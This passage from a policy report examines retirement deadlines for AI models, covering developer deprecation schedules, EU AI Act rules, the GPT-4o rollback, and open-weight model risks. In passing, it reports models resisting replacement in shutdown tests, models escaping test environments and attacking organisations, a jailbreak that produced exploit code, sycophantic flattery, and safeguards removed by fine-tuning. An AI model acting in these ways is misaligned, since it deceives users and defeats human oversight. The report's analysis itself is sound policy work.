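The third objection is that governments choose dates hastily after accidents. HSE's account supports both sides. It says graphic images of harm put pressure on regulators to act quickly, but "regulating slavishly on such occasions is not the answer". It warns that rules made in response to a passing change in public opinion carry "heavy penalties". However, it also says that after a disaster people may lose trust in the company, the regulator and the government, "even if current provisions and arrangements were very good", and that a regulator cannot reassure people who do not trust it.

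Public concern therefore deserves some weight, but the regulator should first ask whether the accident has changed the estimate of risk or only drawn attention to it. Suppose the regulator expected one serious accident every 20 years on average, each independent of the others. The chance of at least one in any five years is about 22 per cent, so a single accident is weak evidence that the estimate was wrong. Three or more in five years would be a strong reason to revise the estimate, because the chance of that is only about 0.2 per cent.

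Waiting also has dangers. HSE warns against "paralysis by analysis", in which people use the need for more information as an excuse for not deciding. A month after the Los Angeles crash, Congress set an unrealistic deadline for train control, whereas Britain took more than ten years after the Clapham Junction crash to ban its Mark 1 coaches. A government could avoid both extremes by promising soon after an accident to set a date, then allowing a fixed period, perhaps a year, to choose it.

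### A default date with judgement at the edges

A regulator can apply the date to everyone by default and consider individual cases only when an owner asks for an exemption. If 50 of the 1,000 lift owners apply and each assessment costs £5,000, the total is £250,000, compared with £5 million for assessing every lift. The saving shrinks as more owners apply. The regulator can discourage weak applications by making owners supply the evidence and by giving every exemption an end date. It can also write common exceptions into the rule, as ORR proposed in 2014 for heritage carriages with certain safety features.

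Judgement is also useful before the date, while the general duty still applies and inspectors can demand cheap precautions such as the gate.

A yearly charge can also allow for differences between owners. Kotowski and colleagues note that a tax equal to the expected harm lets owners use what they know about their own costs. In the lift example, with the disproportion factor of 3, the charge would be £4.8 million ÷ 1,000 = £4,800 a year for each old lift. An owner who could replace her lift a year early for £2,000 would do so, while one facing a £9,000 bill would pay the charge until the ban. None of the six cases tested a charge combined with a ban.

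Regulators can also reward early action. The US Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 set a looser limit on nitrogen oxides for plants that complied early, according to Stavins. A regulator who did the same for dangerous equipment would have to check that the looser requirement still removed most of the risk.

For some hazards, an event is a better trigger than a date. HSE considers a ban an incomplete solution where a hazard is already widespread, and gives the example of asbestos, which owners must remove before demolishing a building. This trigger works because an owner who wants the site cleared has to demolish the building, whereas power companies could avoid triggering New Source Review by putting off maintenance.

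The ban may still be useful after the old equipment has gone. In 2014 ORR considered whether the Mark 1 ban had dealt with a "moment in time" problem and could lapse. It decided that ordinary franchised services would not go back to the old coaches, but that charter companies and other operators outside the franchise system might have financial reasons to do so. It therefore proposed to keep the ban on unmodified coaches, almost nine years after the last of them had left regular service.

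## Dates that already govern AI models

Owners of old ships and trains generally wanted to keep them for longer than regulators would allow, but AI developers often want to retire old models sooner than their customers do. Developers withdraw most versions of their main models within about two and a half years, on dates they choose, usually to make room for a successor. (A version is one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds.) European law also sets dates for older AI, but none of these is a deadline for withdrawing a particular version.

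### The developers' own schedules

Most people use the leading models through servers that belong to the developer or a cloud company. Whoever runs the servers for these hosted models can switch off access for everyone at once. Businesses connect their software to a model through an application programming interface (API), and after a version's retirement date that software gets an error message instead of an answer.

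OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring its main models and three months' notice for specialised versions and image generators. It may withdraw previews, which are early versions for customers to try, with as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI announced GPT-5's retirement on 11 June 2026 and set the shutdown for 11 December, six months later.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. Anthropic gave 181 days' notice for Claude 2 and 189 for Claude Opus 3, but between 60 and 62 days in each of its six announcements since December 2025. In the latest, it set 22 January 2027 as the retirement date for Claude Opus 4.5.

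Google Cloud announces a version's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access to the old version a month before it retires. The table shows how long some versions last on these schedules, counting from the release date or the date in the version's name.

| Version | Dated | Retirement date | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
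| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months |

Two months would have been far too little notice for a tanker owner, who had to order a new ship. A business that uses an AI model can switch to the replacement in minutes, although it may need weeks to check that its software still works. All three companies recommend testing the replacement before relying on it.

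A model version can stay in use after the retirement date on its developer's schedule. OpenAI invites customers who want a model after its shutdown date to ask about paying for dedicated capacity. This resembles an exemption from an equipment retirement deadline, except that the customer negotiates it with a sales team and no regulator attaches conditions. Amazon's Bedrock service and one of Google's cloud services set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a version that Anthropic has retired could still be running there. When OpenAI shuts down a version, it also shuts down the variants that customers made by training that version further.

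### Whether any version was retired for safety

None of the three companies' schedules gives danger as the reason for retiring a particular version. Anthropic says it needs the computing power for new models. OpenAI said a group of shutdowns in 2026 was meant to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models, according to an email that a user copied into *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Google's rule ties a model's retirement to the arrival of its successor.

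OpenAI and Anthropic both introduce their schedules by saying that they retire older models as they launch "safer and more capable" ones. If the new models are safer, regular retirement reduces risk even when nobody intends it to, as scrapping the oldest tankers did. But neither company is saying that it found a particular old model too dangerous to keep.

OpenAI does allow for such a finding. Its notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller versions of both on 14 January 2027. This gave users three months' notice, half the minimum for a generally available model. OpenAI's schedule does not explain the difference. Safety is an unlikely reason, because GPT-4.1 got the same notice as GPT-4o, and the best-known safety complaints concerned GPT-4o alone.

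### GPT-4o: a quick rollback and a slow retirement

OpenAI has withdrawn one model version quickly because of a fault. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

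Several things made the rollback easy. The previous version was still available and had been in use a few days earlier, so OpenAI did not need to build or test a replacement. Few people had had time to grow attached to the new version or adapt their software to it. OpenAI also agreed with its critics that the update was a mistake. Although no regulator ordered the rollback, in British safety law terms it was closer to a prohibition notice than to a retirement deadline, because it responded to a fault in one item and took effect almost at once.

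Removing GPT-4o altogether took much longer. OpenAI took it out of ChatGPT's menu without notice on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Many users protested. Some preferred the older model's style for writing, and others described losing something like a friend. Within about a week OpenAI had restored it for paying customers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

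The second attempt succeeded. *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement, reports that OpenAI set 13 February 2026 as the date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT and said the model accounted for only 0.1 per cent of daily traffic. The figure was low partly because OpenAI had stopped letting people who did not pay choose the model. OpenAI gave only about two weeks' notice.

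Some critics thought GPT-4o was unsafe even without the April update. VentureBeat reported that one of them, identified as Terre, believed training on human feedback had made the model especially likely to flatter users, mirror their emotions and reinforce delusions. He saw the campaign to save the model as evidence of the problem, because it pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement.

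The protests alone cannot show that the model was harming its users, because people also campaign to keep products that are simply useful. They do show that a developer cannot treat popularity as a sign of safety, since some users liked the same behaviour that critics considered dangerous.

OpenAI's later decisions suggest that it did not retire GPT-4o as an urgent safety measure. Businesses could keep using dated versions through the API for 11 months after the model left ChatGPT, and could build them into products for the public. OpenAI would have had little reason to allow this if it had thought the model too dangerous for its own customers.

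### Keeping the weights of retired models

When Anthropic retires a model, requests to that model fail, but the company does not delete the weights. It has committed, in a statement first published in November 2025, to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It hopes eventually to make past models publicly available again.

Anthropic is concerned that retiring a model forces users who value it to switch to another and prevents researchers from comparing it with newer ones. The company also lists risks to safety and to the models' welfare, if they have any. Part of the safety risk is that a model might act to prevent its own replacement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude models sometimes misbehaved when they faced being taken offline.

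Retiring a hosted model, unlike scrapping a tanker, is reversible if the developer preserves the model's weights. If a replacement proved worse, Anthropic could bring the old version back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Investigators could also run a retired version to find out why it caused harm. Anthropic must keep the stored weights secure, because a thief who copied them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

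### What European law requires of older AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI models and the systems built with them. Article 111 deals with those already on the market when its requirements begin. Lawmakers rewrote part of it in July 2026 through European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The full amended text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, sets these dates:

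| Type of AI | Counts as old if marketed or in use before | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark the output by 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems, by use | 2 December 2027 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems, in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
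| High-risk systems for public authorities | The same two dates, by type | Comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |

Parts of the EU's own large databases, such as those for borders and visas, have a separate deadline of 31 December 2030.

A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, can do many different tasks. Its provider must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning dangers that could affect the whole EU. The July amendments did not change the 2027 deadline for older models.

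An old model can meet this deadline without being changed. According to the law firm BCLP, the Commission's guidelines do not require providers to retrain older models, or make them "unlearn" material, where this is impossible. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, adds that a provider must disclose and justify any missing information. A provider may be able to comply mainly by writing documents, whereas Britain's rule for Mark 1 trains required a specified device on each coach. Providers of the most advanced models may also have to add safeguards.

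Few of the best-known hosted models from before August 2025 will still be in service when the deadline arrives. Anthropic has already retired all of its own from the platforms it runs, and OpenAI plans to have shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 by mid-January 2027. The deadline will therefore matter more for versions that other cloud companies keep running and for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

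### Marking AI-generated content

The first of Article 111's deadlines passed on 2 December 2026. By then, providers of AI systems that were on the market before 2 August had to comply with Article 50(2) of the Act, which requires them to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that a computer can detect. Providers of new systems had to comply from 2 August, four months earlier. An earlier version of the amendments would have given existing systems six months, until February 2027, according to agentliability-eu.pages.dev, a website about AI liability.

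This provision is the part of Article 111 most like the deadlines for old machinery. It covers ordinary commercial systems, it requires a specific improvement, and a provider cannot avoid it by leaving the system unchanged. The retrofit is also comparatively easy, because a provider can often add the mark to the output without changing the model.

Article 111 does not exempt old high-risk systems from the Act's outright bans either. Since 2 December, these have included a ban on marketing AI systems intended to create child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system not intended for this if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. That wording brings back some of the judgement of a case-by-case safety test, because what counts as adequate depends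 on the particular system and the best methods available.

### High-risk systems and the one-unit rule

High-risk AI systems fall into two groups. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as software that ranks job applicants. Others are part of a product that already has to meet European safety law, such as a medical device. The original Act would have applied the main requirements to the first group from August 2026 and to the second from August 2027. The amendments moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

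A system already on the market by then can continue without meeting the requirements, unless its provider significantly changes the design. The Act sets no end date on this grandfathering for private users, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If an employment office and a private recruiter use the same old software to rank applicants, only the version intended for the employment office has to meet that deadline.

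Recital 39 of the amending regulation, part of the explanatory text before its articles, extends this protection to units not yet made. A provider that lawfully marketed one unit before the date can keep selling others of the same type and model, without additional requirements or certification, as long as the design stays the same.

Suppose a company has sold 50 copies of its recruitment software by 2 December 2027 and then sells 200 a year for three years. If the exemption covered only the copies already sold, 50 would be exempt. Under the one-unit rule, the number is:

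- 50 + 3 × 200 = 650

The timetable for single-hull tankers applied to each ship individually. Every tanker delivered from July 1996 needed a double hull, even if the shipyard had already built 20 single-hull ships to the same design. The single-hull fleet could therefore only shrink, whereas a protected type of AI system can become more common every year.

The rule is more understandable for physical products. A manufacturer may make identical devices over several years, and requiring it to certify the hundredth when the first 99 are lawful could seem arbitrary. But software costs almost nothing to copy, so one early sale can exempt a very large number of later ones.

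The provider also gains a reason not to improve its system. If a significant change triggers the full requirements, leaving a known weakness alone may be cheaper than redesigning the system to remove it. American power companies put off maintenance for a similar reason.

Developers' retirement schedules may limit how long providers can leave a system unchanged. A recruitment tool built on a hosted model has to switch to another version when the developer retires the one it uses. Neither Article 111 nor the recital specifies whether such a switch counts as a significant change in design. If it does, many exemptions will last only a year or two. Otherwise, a provider could replace the most important part of the system and keep its exemption.

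### The case for postponement and the loophole

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements for reasons similar to those for extending the American train control deadline. The things providers needed in order to comply were not ready. The amending regulation cites delays in technical standards, which tell providers in detail how to meet the law, and in setting up the national authorities that enforce it. Keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs by more than lawmakers thought justified.

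According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the November 2025 proposal made the delay depend on whether standards and testing bodies were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for high-risk uses. The final law sets fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for but could be postponed again if the standards are late again. Lawmakers also gave the Commission some deadlines, including 1 August 2027 for guidance on how the Act fits with existing product law. Unlike the American railroads, providers do not have to report yearly progress in return for the extra time.

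Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, objected that the delay and Article 111 together create a loophole. His objection is strong because the postponement also exempts more systems. The old Article 111 exempted only high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The new one moves that cut-off along with the requirements, by 16 months for high-risk uses and by two years for products. A recruitment system first sold in 2027 would have had to comply under the original timetable. Now it and every later copy can stay exempt indefinitely if the design does not change.

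Missing standards are a good reason to start the requirements later, but not to permanently exempt systems sold during the delay. Lawmakers could have allowed those sales and then required compliance by a set date, as they did for general-purpose models and for public authorities. Providers would have had to retrofit some systems designed before the standards existed, but a two-year period for the work, like the one for general-purpose models, would have addressed much of that concern.

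### The power to withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able, under the European Commission's *Article 93*, to request that a provider restrict the availability of a particular general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". Christoph explains that the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

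The article sets no date, notice period or risk threshold for withdrawing a model. The Commission decides case by case. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of one of the most advanced models offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. A provider could therefore keep its model on the market by agreeing to new safeguards.

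In practice, the AI Office intends to start even more gently. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes informal talks about compliance as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers available if they are not enough. Christoph also doubts that the office has enough people, citing a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the staff supervising general-purpose models should grow to at least 160 by 2030.

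According to PPC Land, enforcement against models marketed before August 2025 starts only in August 2027. If so, the Commission cannot yet use Article 93 against GPT-4o, and OpenAI will have shut the model down long before then.

The July amendments created a second enforcement route, which applies to AI systems rather than the models inside them. The AI Office now supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. It can order corrective action, including withdrawal. If the provider refuses, the Office can charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

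The Commission has not yet announced the withdrawal of any model under these powers. Its closest step has been an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, which *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

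The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

These incidents are an awkward first case for the power to withdraw a model, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at all. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. Even if the Commission proves that, withdrawal would do little about a model not yet on the market. The Commission would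 need to make the company change how it tests its models.

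## Applying a retirement date to an unsafe AI model

The European Commission has not yet ordered a model off the market, but the US government led Anthropic to withdraw one in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received an export control order that barred foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched Fable 5 off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the model the next day with a new safeguard.

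The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The order gave Anthropic no notice and did not specify what improvement would allow the model to return. A retirement deadline would have to set a notice period and the conditions for return, and define the model it covers.

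### Which model the date applies to

A product name is too imprecise to define a ban. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists three dated versions of GPT-4o, and the default version could change whenever OpenAI released a new one. It also cites tests in which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60 per cent at recognising prime numbers. A ban on "GPT-4o" in April 2025 would have covered both the sycophantic update and the earlier version that OpenAI brought back to replace it.

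A dated version is more precise, provided outsiders can tell which one they are using. *Silent Updates* (2026), which sets out questions for judging what developers disclose, asks whether a company reveals which version runs in its chatbot and whether the public can match that version to a published safety test. Without that information, an inspector could not check whether a company had obeyed the ban.

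The regulator could instead ban a set of weights, but that can be too broad. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered with fewer safeguards to a small number of organisations for cyber defence. A ban on the weights would have stopped both products, and no new safeguard could have made either lawful. A ban on the service alone would be too narrow, because the developer could make a trivial change to its filters and call the result a new service.

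The rule for Mark 1 trains suggests a better definition. It banned coaches with an old underframe unless they had a strong new body. A rule for AI could likewise ban a named set of weights unless the provider runs it with specified safeguards. The regulator could identify the weights by their hash, a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash.

A hash identifies only exact copies. Customers often fine-tune a model, training it further on their own examples. The resulting variant has a different hash but may well have the same flaw. A developer that hosts these variants knows which version each came from, and OpenAI already shuts them down along with the original. The rule could therefore include fine-tuned variants by default and let a customer show that its variant is free of the flaw.

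Distillation is harder to deal with because the developer trains a new model to imitate the old one's answers. The new model contains none of the old weights but may still have picked up the flaw, so the regulator would have to test it as a separate model.

### How good a new safeguard must be

An inspector could see whether a Mark 1 coach had the required anti-override device. Anthropic's new safeguard for Fable 5 was a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

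A 99 per cent success rate can still be too low if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, independently of the others:

- chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 per cent

The real chance could be much lower, because similar attempts may all fail for the same reason and the company may close the attacker's account. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. A regulator should still ask for tests of repeated attempts as well as single ones.

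The figure also covers only one technique. Anthropic expects people to find others, and suspects that no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If so, a rule requiring complete resistance would ban every model. If the rule only required developers to block the reported technique, a developer could comply and the model might be unsafe again a week later.

A workable requirement needs a measure of how serious a jailbreak is, and the industry has not agreed on one. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily people can learn the technique. A regulator could then approve a safeguard if independent testers found nothing above a certain score in a set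 number of hours. The approval should expire after a few months, because testers and attackers will have learned more by then.

### Whether the replacement is safer

An earlier date is justified only if users move to something less dangerous. Developers describe their newer models as safer, and some tests support this. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested how often models would break safety rules while controlling a robot that looks after patients. Newer models tended to break them less often.

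Other comparisons found that some updates made models less safe. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested successive releases from four families with harmful requests, some text-only and some with images. The rate of successful attacks fell by 7 per cent for Pixtral models and 5 per cent for Qwen models, but rose by 8 per cent for GPT models and 10 per cent for Claude models. Claude models still had the lowest expected harm of the four. The GPT models had become slightly better at resisting text-only attacks but considerably worse at resisting those with images, so the same update could reduce the risk for a customer who uses only text and increase it for one who also uses images.

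*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) examined whether models would perform harmless tasks, such as translation, on harmful text that a user had pasted in. One update to GPT-3.5 Turbo and one to GPT-4 Turbo increased the risk. Both models are now old, but they show that a version with a later date in its name is not always safer.

None of these tests fully accounts for capability. A newer model may give in to fewer attacks but do more damage each time it does. Suppose an old version gives in to 10 attacks in every 1,000, with £1,000 of harm each time, and its replacement gives in to 5, with £10,000 of harm each time:

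- old version: 10 × £1,000 = £10,000
- replacement: 5 × £10,000 = £50,000

By a simple count of successful attacks, the replacement would look twice as safe, although it would cause five times as much harm.

A deadline could also push a developer to release a replacement too early. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the company's words, it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. If a regulator had required the previous version to be retired that autumn, OpenAI would have had a strong commercial reason to relax its standard and release Astra anyway.

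The replacement can be an older model. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and OpenAI replaced the sycophantic version of GPT-4o with the previous one. Before setting a date, a regulator should test the models that customers are likely to switch to, including older ones.

### Developers, cloud hosts and customers

The Mark 1 ban applied to both the train operator and the owner of the track. A ban on a hosted model should apply to the developer and every cloud company that offers the model, because each can control access on its own platform. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft still had to wait for access on those companies' platforms. If the ban applied only to the developer, a banned version might keep running on another company's servers.

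A developer can switch off a hosted version within hours, so any longer deadline needs a reason, usually that customers' software will stop working. To measure how customers respond to a retirement, Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that replaced a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82 per cent of these replacements came after the shutdown date, and the median replacement was 39 days late.

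Customers given longer notice tended to act earlier. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89 per cent of the replacements came late, compared with 13 per cent after OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a set of tools for building assistants. Kim's main estimate implies that doubling the notice cut the odds of a late replacement by about 60 per cent. Part of the difference may be because Assistants API customers had to rewrite their code instead of just changing a model's name, which could have made them plan ahead.

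The 82 per cent also overstates how many programs broke. Two people checked a sample by hand and found that 45 per cent of the genuine late replacements were planned changes with no mention of a failure. Some of the programs were probably not in active use. Others failed without anyone noticing, and one app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash provides some evidence about movable dates. Google postponed its shutdown from 31 March to 1 June 2026, and customers made 23 to 29 replacements a week from February to July, with no rush before or after either date. In the week after three of Anthropic's firm shutdowns, replacements rose to 25 times their earlier weekly rate. Kim could not tell whether Gemini had no such rush because Google had switched the model off gradually or because the programs in the sample depended on it less.

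A regulator cannot give a year's notice for a dangerous flaw, but it can make short notice more effective. Kim suggests putting a warning in the model's responses to customers' software, because an email may go to a contractor who set up the account and has since left. Customers with fine-tuned models may need extra time, because they changed a median of 693 lines of code, compared with 6 for customers who had only written instructions for the model.

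### Exemptions for research and critical users

Withdrawing a version makes it harder to check research that used it. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. For 41.6 per cent of these mentions, the model's retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication. Safety researchers may also need the withdrawn version to check whether the replacement shares its flaw.

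This exemption is easy to design because retired models are almost never deleted, as Caswell (2026) reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* The regulator could let named researchers use the preserved copy on isolated computers until a set date, with every request recorded. Few researchers would need the public version's speed or scale.

Some organisations need time because they use the old version for important work. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that foreign governments allied to the United States were using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in critical computer systems when they lost access without notice. On 26 June, four days before it lifted the order, the US government restored access for a group of American organisations. This worked much like an exemption for critical users. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable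 5, but the organisations were few and already trusted, so the chance of misuse was lower.

A hospital may also need time to test the replacement. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an updated model can be more accurate on average and still get questions wrong that the old version got right. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which answers would get worse. A hospital would therefore have to run the replacement on a large sample of its own past cases and look for new errors as well as checking the average score.

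### An invented example with three dates

Suppose testers find that Model A, a hosted model, can give effective help with breaking into company networks if a user words the request in a certain way. The developer adds a temporary filter on the first day, which stops most but not all of these requests. Model B lacks the flaw and is no more dangerous in other ways. Each successful misuse of Model A causes £100,000 of harm on average. All the figures in this example are invented.

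Three groups use Model A:

- Members of the public use it in a chatbot. Even with the filter, they cause four successful misuses a week, or £400,000 of harm. Moving them to Model B on the first day would cause £50,000 of inconvenience in total.
- Businesses have built it into their software. They are identifiable customers, and misuse through their products happens once every two weeks, or £50,000 of harm a week.
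- Hospitals use it to sort referrals. Only their staff can send requests, so misuse happens about once in 100 weeks, or £1,000 of harm a week.

The developer should move the public to Model B immediately, because one week's delay would cost eight times as much as it could possibly save. The other two groups need a comparison of misuse before the shutdown with the disruption that the shutdown causes. Disruption falls as customers get more time to test Model B:

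| Notice | Businesses: misuse + disruption | Hospitals: misuse + disruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | £0 + £1,000,000 = £1,000,000 | £0 + £5,000,000 = £5,000,000 |
| 2 weeks | £100,000 + £500,000 = £600,000 | £2,000 + £4,500,000 = £4,502,000 |
| 4 weeks | £200,000 + £250,000 = £450,000 | £4,000 + £4,000,000 = £4,004,000 |
| 8 weeks | £400,000 + £150,000 = £550,000 | £8,000 + £3,000,000 = £3,008,000 |
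| 26 weeks | £1,300,000 + £120,000 = £1,420,000 | £26,000 + £100,000 = £126,000 |
| 52 weeks | £2,600,000 + £110,000 = £2,710,000 | £52,000 + £90,000 = £142,000 |

The best of these options is four weeks for businesses and 26 weeks for hospitals. If the regulator gives misuse three times as much weight as disruption, the best deadline for businesses becomes two weeks (£300,000 + £500,000 = £800,000) and the best deadline for hospitals stays at 26 weeks.

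The dates depend on misuse staying at the same level. If someone published an easy way around the filter on the first day and misuse rose tenfold, the businesses would cause £500,000 of harm a week, and it would be best to cut them off at once. The hospitals could still have 26 weeks. A staged deadline therefore needs a clause that lets the regulator bring each date forward, and businesses should have a basic fallback ready from the first day in case the regulator uses it.

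### Open-weight models after release

None of this would work for a model that people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss-120b, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing the copies they have.

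Old open-weight models remain popular. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted downloads from Hugging Face up to 23 May 2026:

| Model | Year of release | Total downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2024 | 152.4 million |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 2023 | 58.7 million |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 31.2 million |

These totals do not measure how many people still use each model. Automated tests may download the same model thousands of times, while a company may download it once and serve it to millions of people. The direct evidence of current use comes from *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reports a year of daily internet scans for publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. The number of servers grew from 10,473 to 16,059. Someone was running Llama 3 or the standard Mistral model on almost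 every day of the study.

The owners of these servers rarely updated them. Xu and colleagues looked at five security flaws in Ollama itself and found that at most 2.9 per cent of the servers with a flawed version had upgraded by the end of the study. They measured upgrades to the program rather than to the models, but an owner who ignores a security fix will probably also miss a notice about a model. Developers who build open-weight models into their software also seldom remove them. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, found 1,426 model changes across hundreds of open-source projects. Additions made up 89 per cent of these changes, removals 8 per cent and replacements 3 per cent.

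A retirement date could still bind cloud companies, websites that distribute models and businesses that use them commercially. Ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for about 47 per cent of the server sightings in the Ollama study, so requiring those ten to warn or disconnect customers could reach many of the servers. But hosts may have stopped running a model before its retirement date. Lambert and Brand found that Llama models' share of the open-model text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, fell from 37 per cent to zero between January and August 2025. The data cover only the ten most-used models each month, so a little use may have continued. Meanwhile, people kept downloading Llama models and building new ones from them.

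The upgrade route is also much weaker. Anyone who runs the weights can switch off a separate filter, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5, and can remove safeguards inside the model by fine-tuning it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), current safeguards typically fail across the full range of changes users can make, including compressing a model, merging it with another and distilling it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes newer, tamper-resistant safeguards as promising but at an early stage.

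Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to have a longer-lasting effect. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science can durably reduce a model's ability to help with it, but that removing narrow topics or rude language does not have the same lasting effect. The evidence is mixed even for whole fields, and one attempt with gpt-oss did not work. A developer has to remove the material before training, so a retirement deadline could not require this as a retrofit for copies that people already have.

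How useful a date would be depends on whom the flaw harms. If a model gives its own users bad medical advice, most businesses will stop using it once the law requires it, and the ban will prevent most of the harm. If criminals use the model to plan attacks, the ban will mainly take it away from people who were not misusing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that many users lack the skill or motivation to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated criminals remain a concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) regards the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable, and therefore recommends both preparing society for their risks and making the models safer.

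### Alternatives to a fixed date

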